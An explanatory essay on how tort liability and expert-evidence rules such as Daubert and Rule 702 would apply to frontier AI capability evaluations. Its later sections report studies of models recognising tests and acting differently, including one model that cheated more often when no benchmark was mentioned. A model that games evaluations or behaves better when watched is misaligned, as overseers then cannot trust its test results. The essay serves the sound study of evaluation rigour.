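Viscusi had tested whether a sound analysis would do any better. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service one of several versions of a car accident case. In the main versions, the company had not installed a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much. He later ran two more versions with 206 other people.

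| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis using the road safety regulator's $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Later study: a staff engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Later study: analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

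The company that valued lives most highly, and followed the government's own method, received the largest penalty. Its decision not to make the fix was correct by that method, since the fix cost $4 million per life saved and the regulator valued a life at $3 million. Viscusi suspects that jurors used the company's figure as an anchor and went above it to send a stronger message.

His accounts differ on whether risk analysis made punitive awards more frequent. The abstract of his original paper, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), reports that it did, while his 2015 summary says that the rate did not change. The rate had little room to rise, since 85% of participants wanted to punish even the company that had done no analysis. The evidence for an effect on the size of the award is firmer.

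Viscusi connects these awards to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows it happened. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist MacCoun accepts the results but doubts this explanation. Every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot by itself explain why some versions led to larger awards than others. Viscusi also did not show that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that jurors may simply disagree with risk analysts about what makes a company blameworthy. If so, better instructions about probability would not change their minds.

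The design of the experiment supports MacCoun's suggestion. The company that did no analysis said it had thought any risk would be insignificant, while the others had expected deaths and put a price on them. Participants may have been punishing companies for going ahead when they knew people would die, which many people consider worse than misjudging a risk. After an earlier trial over a driver burned in a General Motors truck, jurors kept telling an interviewer that the company "knew".

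The experiment was also an imperfect model of a trial. MacCoun notes that such studies can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in court. In the version with a fuller explanation, the median returned to $1 million, and a competent defence lawyer would offer such an explanation.

Viscusi believes that carmakers learned to stop analysing risks. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars over an ignition switch linked to at least thirteen deaths. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect", and its 315-page report on the affair mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Viscusi infers that the earlier verdicts were a likely cause. That is plausible, but he has no direct evidence, and the wish to avoid expensive recalls would have been reason enough to discourage such talk.

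### Whether to run, record or share an evaluation

Frontier developers are often in the carmakers' position. They keep finding dangerous abilities in their evaluations, and they release the models with safeguards that reduce the risk without removing it. If victims of an attack sued, they could use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They would ask for test transcripts, drafts of the risk assessment, messages from staff who wanted more time, and any estimate of what a delay would cost. Involving lawyers would protect only some of this, because legal privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice but not the test results themselves.

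A developer might therefore prefer its staff to discuss bad results in person rather than in writing. Deleting records once it expects a lawsuit is riskier. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds that a party meant to deprive its opponent of electronic evidence may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, but this presumption does not apply to a test that was never run.

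A developer that publishes a new way of drawing out dangerous abilities makes it harder for competitors to claim ignorance, since under *Borel* they should know about it. Publishing also proves that the developer itself knew. If the developer keeps quiet, the public can't take precautions, and Berger would count the silence as a wrong in itself.

Some invented figures show how the incentives could work. Suppose an untested model has a 1% chance of enabling the $10 billion attack, so the expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million evaluation would lead to safeguards that halve the chance, reducing the expected harm by $50 million, so the developer ought to run it. But suppose victims win 10% of the time without an evaluation, because they can't prove what it would have found, and 40% of the time with one, because they have the company's own warnings. Leaving aside the cost of the safeguards,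 the developer's expected costs under different rules are as follows.

| Rule | Victims' chance of winning: no test / test | Cost without the test | Cost with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 10% / 40% | $10 million | $40 million |
| Limited protection for the records | 10% / 10% | $10 million | $25 million |
| Adverse inference from the missing test | 60% / 40% | $60 million | $40 million |
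| Both | 60% / 10% | $60 million | $25 million |

Protecting the records does not make the test worthwhile here. It removes the penalty for knowledge, but the developer still saves money by staying ignorant. If the developer were equally likely to lose in court with or without the test, it would pay for the test only if victims won more than 40% of the time. An adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that a missing test would have gone badly, makes the test worthwhile even if the records are unprotected. The numbers could be quite different, but when victims rarely win lawsuits over an untested model, the immunity for ignorance matters more than the penalty for knowledge.

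Protection also disadvantages victims. Viscusi would let a company use its risk analysis in its defence but stop plaintiffs from introducing it separately, if the analysis followed federal procedures and used the government's value for a life. A company would get no protection if its own analysis favoured a safety measure that it refused to adopt. AI has no equivalent of the official value for a life. A broad version of the rule could also keep the jury from seeing records that show carelessness, such as a spreadsheet that counts refusals as failed attacks. Letting the jury see everything would be safer, with punitive damages, but not compensation, barred where the only complaint is that the developer weighed risks against costs.

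Some AI laws now impose a direct duty to assess, which doesn't depend on a lawsuit after harm. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping the evaluation would have to exceed $30 million. Chemical regulation offers some evidence that such duties work. Wagner cites a review that found enough data for at least a partial hazard assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which the law required companies to test, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals.

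Requiring developers to report bad results without requiring them to test would be a mistake. US chemical law long did roughly this, and only about 17% of manufacturers' notices for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. Lin would treat the failure to test as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole, so that courts could order the missing tests before anyone is hurt.

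An adverse inference needs a clear minimum for testing, or Pierce's orange juice problem returns. Wagner wanted a panel of scientists to set that minimum, and until then would have accepted one or two short laboratory studies. She kept it low because a company facing a heavy penalty should be able to tell in advance whether it has complied. For a capability evaluation, a comparable minimum might be testing a version of the model without its refusals and having someone read the transcripts of the failures.

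## How do courts decide whether an expert's prediction is reliable enough to be heard?

Jurors who must decide whether 100 trials were enough will depend on expert witnesses, and a judge first decides which experts they may hear. Lawyers call this question admissibility, and distinguish it from weight, which is how far the jury believes a witness it has heard. Admissibility can decide a lawsuit, because a plaintiff usually loses before trial if the judge excludes their only expert on an essential point, such as what a better test would have found. The same rules apply to a developer's experts when they explain why the model looked safe.

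### From Frye to Daubert

American courts long used a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to hear an expert on an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court required a scientific technique to have gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge can apply *Frye* without understanding the science, by finding out what scientists think of it. But the test excludes a sound new method until the field accepts it, and admits a poor method if the whole field believes in it. A customary care standard has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

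The Supreme Court abandoned *Frye* for the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), one of the Bendectin cases. The families' experts had relied on animal studies and a fresh analysis of published data about mothers who took the drug, and the lower courts had excluded them because the field did not accept that approach. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer essential, but that trial judges must make sure scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. It suggested some questions, now known as the Daubert factors:

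- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- How often does it give wrong results, and do any standards control its use?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Judges can drop a question that doesn't suit the evidence, and they have added others, such as whether the expert did the research independently of the lawsuit. Plaintiffs in a negligence case may be able to stay in state court, where the rules vary. Most states now use a test like *Daubert*, but New York, Illinois and Washington still use *Frye*.

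### Too big a leap

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to look at an expert's methods, not the conclusions. It weakened that distinction four years later in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner was an electrician who often put his hands and arms into transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs. He had also smoked for about eight years. He developed lung cancer, and his experts were going to testify that PCBs had helped cause it. The trial judge excluded their testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling.

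Joiner's experts had relied on studies of infant mice that were injected with massive doses of PCBs and developed a different cancer from his. They also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers declined to blame PCBs for the deaths at an Italian factory. Another did not mention PCBs, and the people in a third had also eaten toxic rice oil. Joiner argued that the judge had merely disagreed with his experts' conclusions. The Court answered that conclusions and methods are "not entirely distinct". It said that a judge may exclude an opinion if the analytical gap between it and the data is too great, and that an expert's own assurance cannot fill that gap.

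In a partial dissent reproduced by FindLaw, Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that the Court had seen enough to judge whether the testimony of Joiner's experts was reliable. He noted that they had cited the work of at least thirteen researchers, but only one of those studies was in the record. The Court also told appeals courts to overturn rulings on whether to admit expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same evaluation, and an appeals court could uphold both rulings.

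Two years later, in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and to experts who rely mainly on experience. A minivan's tyre had blown out, killing a passenger. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect whenever a tyre showed fewer than two of four signs that its owner had overloaded or underinflated it. The minivan's tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. It also showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson dismissed them as insignificant. He could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

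The Court accepted that a qualified person can often identify abuse by looking at a tyre, but it agreed with the trial judge that Carlson could not do so for this tyre with his two-sign rule. Experts must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that they would use in their own field. Carlson had worked at Michelin for ten years, and the Court observed that nobody had argued he would have called a similar tyre defective on these grounds in a report to his employer. The Court also said that general acceptance within a discipline does not show reliability if the discipline itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

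Comparing an expert's testimony with their ordinary work could create problems for an AI developer. If its expert tells the jury that 100 trials were enough, the plaintiffs can look for an internal message in which the same person asked for 1,000.

### Rule 702 since December 2023

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains most of these ideas. The current text, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces published when the rule reached military courts in 2025, requires a witness with suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party that offers the witness must also show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that:

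- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the expert had "sufficient facts or data" to work from;
- (c) the principles and methods behind the testimony are reliable; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them to the facts of the case.

The burden of proof existed before 2023, but it was hard to find. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* quotes a memorandum by the chair of the committee that drafted the change, who wrote that the old rule did not state the standard and that *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote. Many judges had let jurors decide whether an expert had enough data, a question the judges should have decided themselves. Fixing this took six years, according to the committee's reporter, Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of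 Evidence 702*.

The committee also changed (d), which used to require only that the expert had applied the methods reliably. The new wording covers the opinion itself, so even an expert who applied the methods reliably can't claim more than they support. In its note, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to these four requirements, not to the event the expert predicts. In the network example, the extra testing is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of the attack by more than one in 500. The victims' expert can offer an estimate of 1% if the method behind it is reliable, even if the judge does not think the estimate is correct. The developer's expert may say 0.1%, and the jury may hear both.

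### Predictions that were usually wrong

The Supreme Court once allowed expert testimony based on a kind of forecast with a very poor record. Thomas Barefoot had murdered a Texas police officer, and the jury could sentence him to death only if it found that he would probably be violent again. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered a hypothetical question about a man with his history. One, James Grigson, said he was "100% sure" that such a man would commit more violence.

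The American Psychiatric Association told the California court in *Tarasoff* that therapists could not reliably predict violence, and it repeated this to the US Supreme Court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). The best research suggested that such predictions were right no more than one time in three. The Court still allowed psychiatrists to give them as evidence and upheld the death sentence. The majority wrote that excluding this testimony would be like asking it "to disinvent the wheel", since judges and parole boards routinely predict behaviour. It noted that the Association had not claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusted cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose the mistakes.

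No opposing expert testified at Barefoot's trial. Texas law allowed $500 for investigation and experts to defendants who were too poor to pay. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that one might accept such testimony in a routine lawsuit for money, but not when a life was at stake. Ten years later he wrote the Court's opinion in *Daubert*. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the Court's most "roundly-criticized" criminal procedure decision in modern history.

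The one-in-three figure covers only the people psychiatrists call dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prisoners would be violent after release. Psychiatrists call 150 of them dangerous, and 50 of those turn out to be violent. The psychiatrists are wrong about two-thirds of the prisoners they call dangerous, but they are wrong about only 50 of the 850 they call safe, so their overall error rate is 15%. Their forecasts are also informative, because a prisoner they call dangerous has a 33% chance of being violent, compared with about 6% for the others.

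A method can have several error rates, and the right one to use depends on the decision being made. A one-in-three chance that a man will kill might justify warning a potential victim, as in *Tarasoff*, but it does not justify telling jurors that he certainly will. When a developer has judged its model safe to release, the most useful figure is how often judgments like that are wrong.

*Barefoot* gives little help to anyone who wants to introduce a weak forecast in a federal negligence suit. The majority pointed out that it was deciding what the Constitution forbids in a state criminal trial, not what the federal rules of evidence allow.

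### Hansen's ice sheets

*Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie* (2007) is a much better precedent for forecasts of unprecedented harm. Carmakers and dealers asked a federal court to strike down Vermont's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars. *A Closer Look at Green Mountain Chrysler v. Crombie* (Leske, 2012) describes the case as the first US ruling on whether such limits conflict with federal fuel economy law. Judge William Sessions ruled for Vermont, and in doing so had to decide whether to hear testimony from James Hansen, a climatologist who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies.

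Hansen predicted that two to three degrees Celsius of warming would take the climate past a tipping point, after which changes would become much faster. Ice sheets might then break up instead of melting steadily. In 2005 he had written that this would probably raise the sea by at least six metres within a century, but he admitted that no existing model could predict the amount or the timing. As evidence, he cited the end of the last ice age, when the sea rose about twenty metres in four hundred years, although the pressure on the climate was much weaker than it is now. He also had satellite measurements of shrinking ice, and records showing that the frequency of earthquakes in Greenland's ice had doubled between 1993 and 1999 and again by 2005.

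The carmakers said that the tipping point and the ice sheet predictions met none of the Daubert factors. Sessions went through them.

Nobody had tested the theory by controlled experiment, and the carmakers had not said what experiment they wanted. Sessions said that the only conclusive test would be to wait for the disaster, and that excluding Hansen's testimony because it had not happened yet would be "ridiculous". Scientists could test a prediction on this scale only against the historical record and model results.

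The prediction had no error rate. Sessions would have expected one for a medical screening test, which doctors use repeatedly, but not for a single prediction about the future of the Earth.

**Peer review.** Hansen's views on ice had received little peer review. His 2005 article was an editorial essay that was not peer-reviewed, and a peer-reviewed paper came out four days after he testified. Sessions did not consider this factor decisive. The publications at least showed that Hansen had presented his views to other scientists and had not invented them for the lawsuit.

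**General acceptance.** The carmakers' own expert, the climatologist John Christy, agreed that burning fossil fuels was the main cause of the rise in carbon dioxide, that this rise warmed the planet, and that the climate can respond disproportionately. On ice, Sessions cited a peer-reviewed article concluding that a sea-level rise of many metres could not be ruled out.

**The analytical gap.** The carmakers pointed out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, had predicted a sea-level rise of only 18 to 59 centimetres. Sessions thought the comparison misleading because the panel's figure left out the break-up of ice sheets. Experts commonly extrapolate from existing data, and he found no excessive gap between the data and the prediction.

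He also had no jury to protect from weak expert testimony. Jurors may give an expert's testimony special weight, but he was used to judging expert witnesses and could discount the weak parts himself. A judge in the network case might be stricter with evidence of the same quality if a jury were going to hear it.

The judge's reasoning is least convincing on general acceptance. By the court's summary, Hansen thought a large rise was "virtually certain" if emissions kept growing. Scientists who cannot rule out a large rise have not agreed with that. Christy accepted many of Hansen's premises, but *Joiner* concerns the gap between premises and conclusion.

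The carmakers called Hansen's opinions "pure speculation", and they had a serious argument. Judges screen experts because jurors can't easily tell knowledge from confidence. If nobody can test a forecast, count its errors or point to much peer review, the court must rely largely on the expert's reputation, which *Joiner* forbids. If courts excuse a forecast because its subject is so large, the claims that are hardest to check get the least scrutiny. Christy made a related complaint that climate models were "scientifically crude at best". Two of the models in the case differed enough to matter for planning, with one predicting that New England would warm by six degrees Fahrenheit by 2100 and the other predicting ten.

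This argument would exclude nearly every scientist on either side, leaving the court to decide about a long-term danger without any science. Parts of Hansen's forecast could also be checked, since other researchers could measure the flow of the ice and the height of ancient seas and disagree with him about both. Sessions was right to hear him, but the argument has some force against the figures of six metres and a century. Under the 2023 wording, a judge could admit testimony that rapid collapse is a serious risk and still exclude a confident figure that the evidence doesn't support.

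The amendment might also change how a judge would handle the satellite data, which covered only a few years. Sessions treated the short record as a question of weight. Today a judge would first have to find that the expert probably had sufficient data. Sessions had in effect made that finding, because the satellite was one of several sources.

### A good method badly used

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic methods in which an examiner compares two samples, such as fingerprints or bite marks, and judges whether they have the same source. The report separated two questions that courts had tended to treat as one. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown that examiners get consistent and accurate results with it and have measured how often they are wrong. It has "validity as applied" if the particular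 examiner was able to use it properly, did so in this case, and did not overstate the result. The two kinds of validity correspond to requirements (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

Fingerprint comparison passed the first test, but with more errors than jurors might expect. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the false-match rate could have been as high as 1 in 306 cases in one study and 1 in 18 in another. A particular comparison could still be worthless. PCAST was concerned about examiners who look at the suspect's print and then change their description of the smudged print from the crime scene.

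Bite-mark analysis failed the first test. Dentists had testified about bite marks for decades, but the available studies suggested that examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

Decades of use had not revealed the problem because forensic examiners rarely find out that they were wrong. A conviction seems to confirm a match, even though the jury may have convicted because of it. When FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 hair matches that examiners had made under a microscope, they found that the hairs in 9 of them came from different people. Predictions of violence are also hard to check. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could learn what he would have done if he had lived. A developer that withholds a model may likewise never learn whether it was dangerous.

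PCAST would therefore not accept experience, professional certificates or widespread use as substitutes for measured accuracy. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on admissibility, and most courts have kept admitting fingerprint and firearms evidence, sometimes with limits on what the examiner may claim. Eric Lander, PCAST's co-chair, had also asked the rules committee for reliability standards. Capra recalls that Lander wondered whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and attach a long note about forensic evidence, but it could not, because such notes may only explain real changes to the text.

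PCAST's approach suits often-repeated tasks with checkable answers. It would be too strict for Hansen's forecast, since nobody can count how often climatologists correctly predict the collapse of ice sheets. When checking is possible, however, a witness has much less excuse for not doing it.

### Help for judges, and evidence from machines

Many federal judges consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a nonbinding guide from the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency. The fourth edition came out at the end of December 2025, fourteen years after the third, and added chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science. The Center removed the climate chapter from its version in February 2026 after Republican state attorneys general complained that it favored one side in current lawsuits.

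The rules committee has been considering how courts should treat machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. Under an early draft of proposed Rule 707, reported by Law360, a court could admit such evidence only if it met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. Output from basic scientific instruments would be exempt. In the network case, the rule might apply if a party offered an AI system's analysis of the attacker's logs without calling anyone to explain it. If an expert relied on the same analysis, Rule 702 would apply as it does now.

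The committee held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). One witness at the January 2026 hearing objected that Rule 702 describes human experts and that every judge would have to adapt it to models and algorithms. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem, according to Williams (2026) in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant.

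Williams writes that the senior rules committee sent proposed Rule 707 back for revision and further study in June 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the evidence committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn. The rule is therefore still a draft, and a developer whose staff used one AI model to grade another's answers will normally need a human expert who can defend the grading under Rule 702.

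## How do today's capability evaluations measure up to those tests?

Capability evaluations have a clear advantage over James Hansen's forecast about ice sheets because anyone with access to the model can rerun them. But the developer usually also draws a conclusion from the score. From a score such as Astra's 63% on OpenAI's biology questions, for example, it might conclude that the model doesn't need stronger safeguards. Most developers could defend their scores in court. Their conclusions, which the victims of an attack would challenge, are much weaker under the Daubert factors.

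### Do the tests predict anything?

Evaluators rarely test the danger itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of bioweapons. Testers can't observe whether an amateur builds one with a model's help, so they might instead check whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

For biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared such stand-ins with work in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety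 filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, announced in advance, was the share of participants who completed three core tasks.

Models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no clear difference.

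| Measure | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The gap in the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The AI group seemed to do better at growing cells, though the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by about 40%, with a plausible range from a 26% fall to a 162% rise.

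Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is only weak evidence that the models were safe. Just nine people completed the core tasks, and if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which makes the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and a determined attacker might use the models better. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

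In court, this trial would cause problems for both sides. A plaintiff's expert who argued from a high benchmark score that a model gives novices real help would be repeating an inference that failed in the largest public trial so far. A developer that cited the trial to show that a late 2026 model is harmless would leave an analytical gap at least as wide as the one in *Joiner*.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to make uplift, the extra harm a person can do with a model compared with existing tools, a core measure of safety. Some developers already measure it. Anthropic ran two biological uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, alongside expert testing and automated tests. But an eight-week trial is slow when developers release new models every few months. Large trials would probably be more useful if run occasionally, to find out which quick tests predict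 uplift. The Frontier Model Forum similarly proposes using realistic simulations to set the pass marks for narrower tests.

### Peer review and publication

Developers publish their system cards themselves, without a journal's referees. Outside scientists can still find mistakes if a card gives them enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for that detail after consulting 23 experts from government, industry and research. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and has six groups of questions:

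- what threat the test relates to, and which results would raise or settle the concern;
- how the testers built and graded the test;
- which version of the model they used, and how they elicited its abilities;
- how the model scored, with a measure of uncertainty;
- how human experts or another baseline scored;
- how the developer interpreted the results, including what would have changed its mind.

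Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one evaluation, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were not met by any report. No report contained an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

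In one case, a missing detail hid a real difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had said which version it used, but not that the easier version might not show a difference between the two models.

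For a court, the most serious of the three omissions that Reed and colleagues highlight is the last, a developer's failure to say which results would have worried it. Without that statement, the developer can explain away almost any score. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests, but neither had said publicly how the results would combine to change its conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that such a statement need not bind the company, because the right interpretation may change as evidence comes in.

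The industry had already agreed that reports should contain more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) called for reports to include one example question, with the hazardous details removed, and full methods for public benchmarks. Reed and colleagues found no example question in reports that three of the Forum's members published over the next few months.

Their study is small, and all three reports came out before STREAM. They also had the impression that reporting was improving. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer that tested a model with its refusals on could score well by saying so plainly, although any expert reading the report would then see the flaw.

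Some details would help attackers, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give those details to an independent body, which can confirm publicly that the work was sound. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it tested before release, such as GPT-5.5. A judge would probably consider these reports closer to peer review than anything a developer writes about itself.

### What a run of failures rules out

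No developer can reliably say how often its below-threshold findings are wrong. Each makes only a few a year and may never learn that one was mistaken. Errors can also carry over from one model to the next. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had already given that rating to the more capable Fable 5. By August it had raised its rating to low.

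But a developer can calculate how much its own test results rule out. Suppose a model succeeds on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that survives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

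This is close to 3/n when n is large. The developer in the network case had 100 failures, so it can rule out a success rate above about 3%. It would need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | Almost certain |
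| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding even once at or below 5%, the developer needs about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker might make. That is practical for short questions but not for realistic attacks. Astra needed up to 12 hours for its attack on an operating-system kernel. If each trial took that long, 3,000 trials run one at a time would take 36,000 hours, or about four years.

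Lawyers could easily misuse these figures. The 3% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. The probability that the rate is below 3% also depends on other evidence, such as how similar models performed, so an expert who put it at 95% from these results alone would be claiming more than the method supports.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns this reasoning into a formal test. The tester assumes that the model's capability is at or above some threshold, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the observed results too unlikely. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported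 no dangerous capability were too small to rule it out at the thresholds their policy claims implied, though the models may still have been harmless. A developer could also dispute the threshold, since safety frameworks seldom state one as a success rate.

A test that allows no successes can be too strict, as well as have too few trials. If the threshold is 0.1% and a model's true success rate is 0.05%, the model has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a success, so the developer would usually fail to clear it even though it is below the threshold. Allowing one success raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

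Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that checking results as they arrive, and stopping once they are clear enough, can save up to 40% of the trials on average if the capability is absent. That saving must come from these larger tests. No method can cut the 3,000 trials to 1,800 at the same level of confidence, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would fail 1,800 trials in a row about 17% of the time.

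Testing for several dangers also raises the number of trials needed, because each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. With ten dangers, the simplest correction cuts the permitted error for each from 5% to 0.5%, so the developer needs about 5,300 clean trials per danger.

### When the trials are not independent or realistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model always failed a task it had failed once, they would contain no more information than ten trials. The limit would then rise from 3% to 26%.

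NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that the US standards agency issued in February 2026, distinguishes how well a model does on a benchmark's questions from how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only some of those questions, but it is nearly always what a court would care about. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer's cyber tests included 23 private hacking challenges. A model that failed all 23 could still solve 12% of similar challenges.

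Even the wider population may not include what an attacker would do, because attackers look for a task or method that works rather than picking one at random. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More trials of the original test would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. So an expert who recites the formula but can't defend the elicitation has not shown that the model is incapable.

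A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which could make a capability score too low. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal awareness of a test seemed to influence a choice it made. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly said how the model's behaviour changed.

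The available experiments give conflicting results on whether models behave better when tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that six models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but it performed better when told the evaluation's true purpose and worse when told a false one.

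Both experiments concern how models behave rather than what they can do, so they do not prove that capability scores are too low. But they mean that a developer can't simply add a standard correction to its results.

### Standards for running an evaluation

No binding technical standard specifies how to run a capability evaluation. In January 2026, when NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Six months later, government bodies from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, completed more specific advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

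Under this guidance, evaluators define what they want to measure before they start. They calculate, where possible, how many questions they need, and they report the uncertainty in the result. They record whether the model's safeguards were on, and why. They also read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and look for subtle refusals. A developer that recorded refusals as failed attacks without investigating why the model refused would have missed several of these steps.

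Some departures from the guidance matter more than others. The Network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes is adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. But this usually makes the model look more capable than it is, so if the model fails anyway, the mistake does little to undermine a finding that it lacks the ability. The same is true when a model has seen the questions in training, which NIST is trying to avoid by using blind data in a new testing programme, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Counting refusals as failures is worse because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

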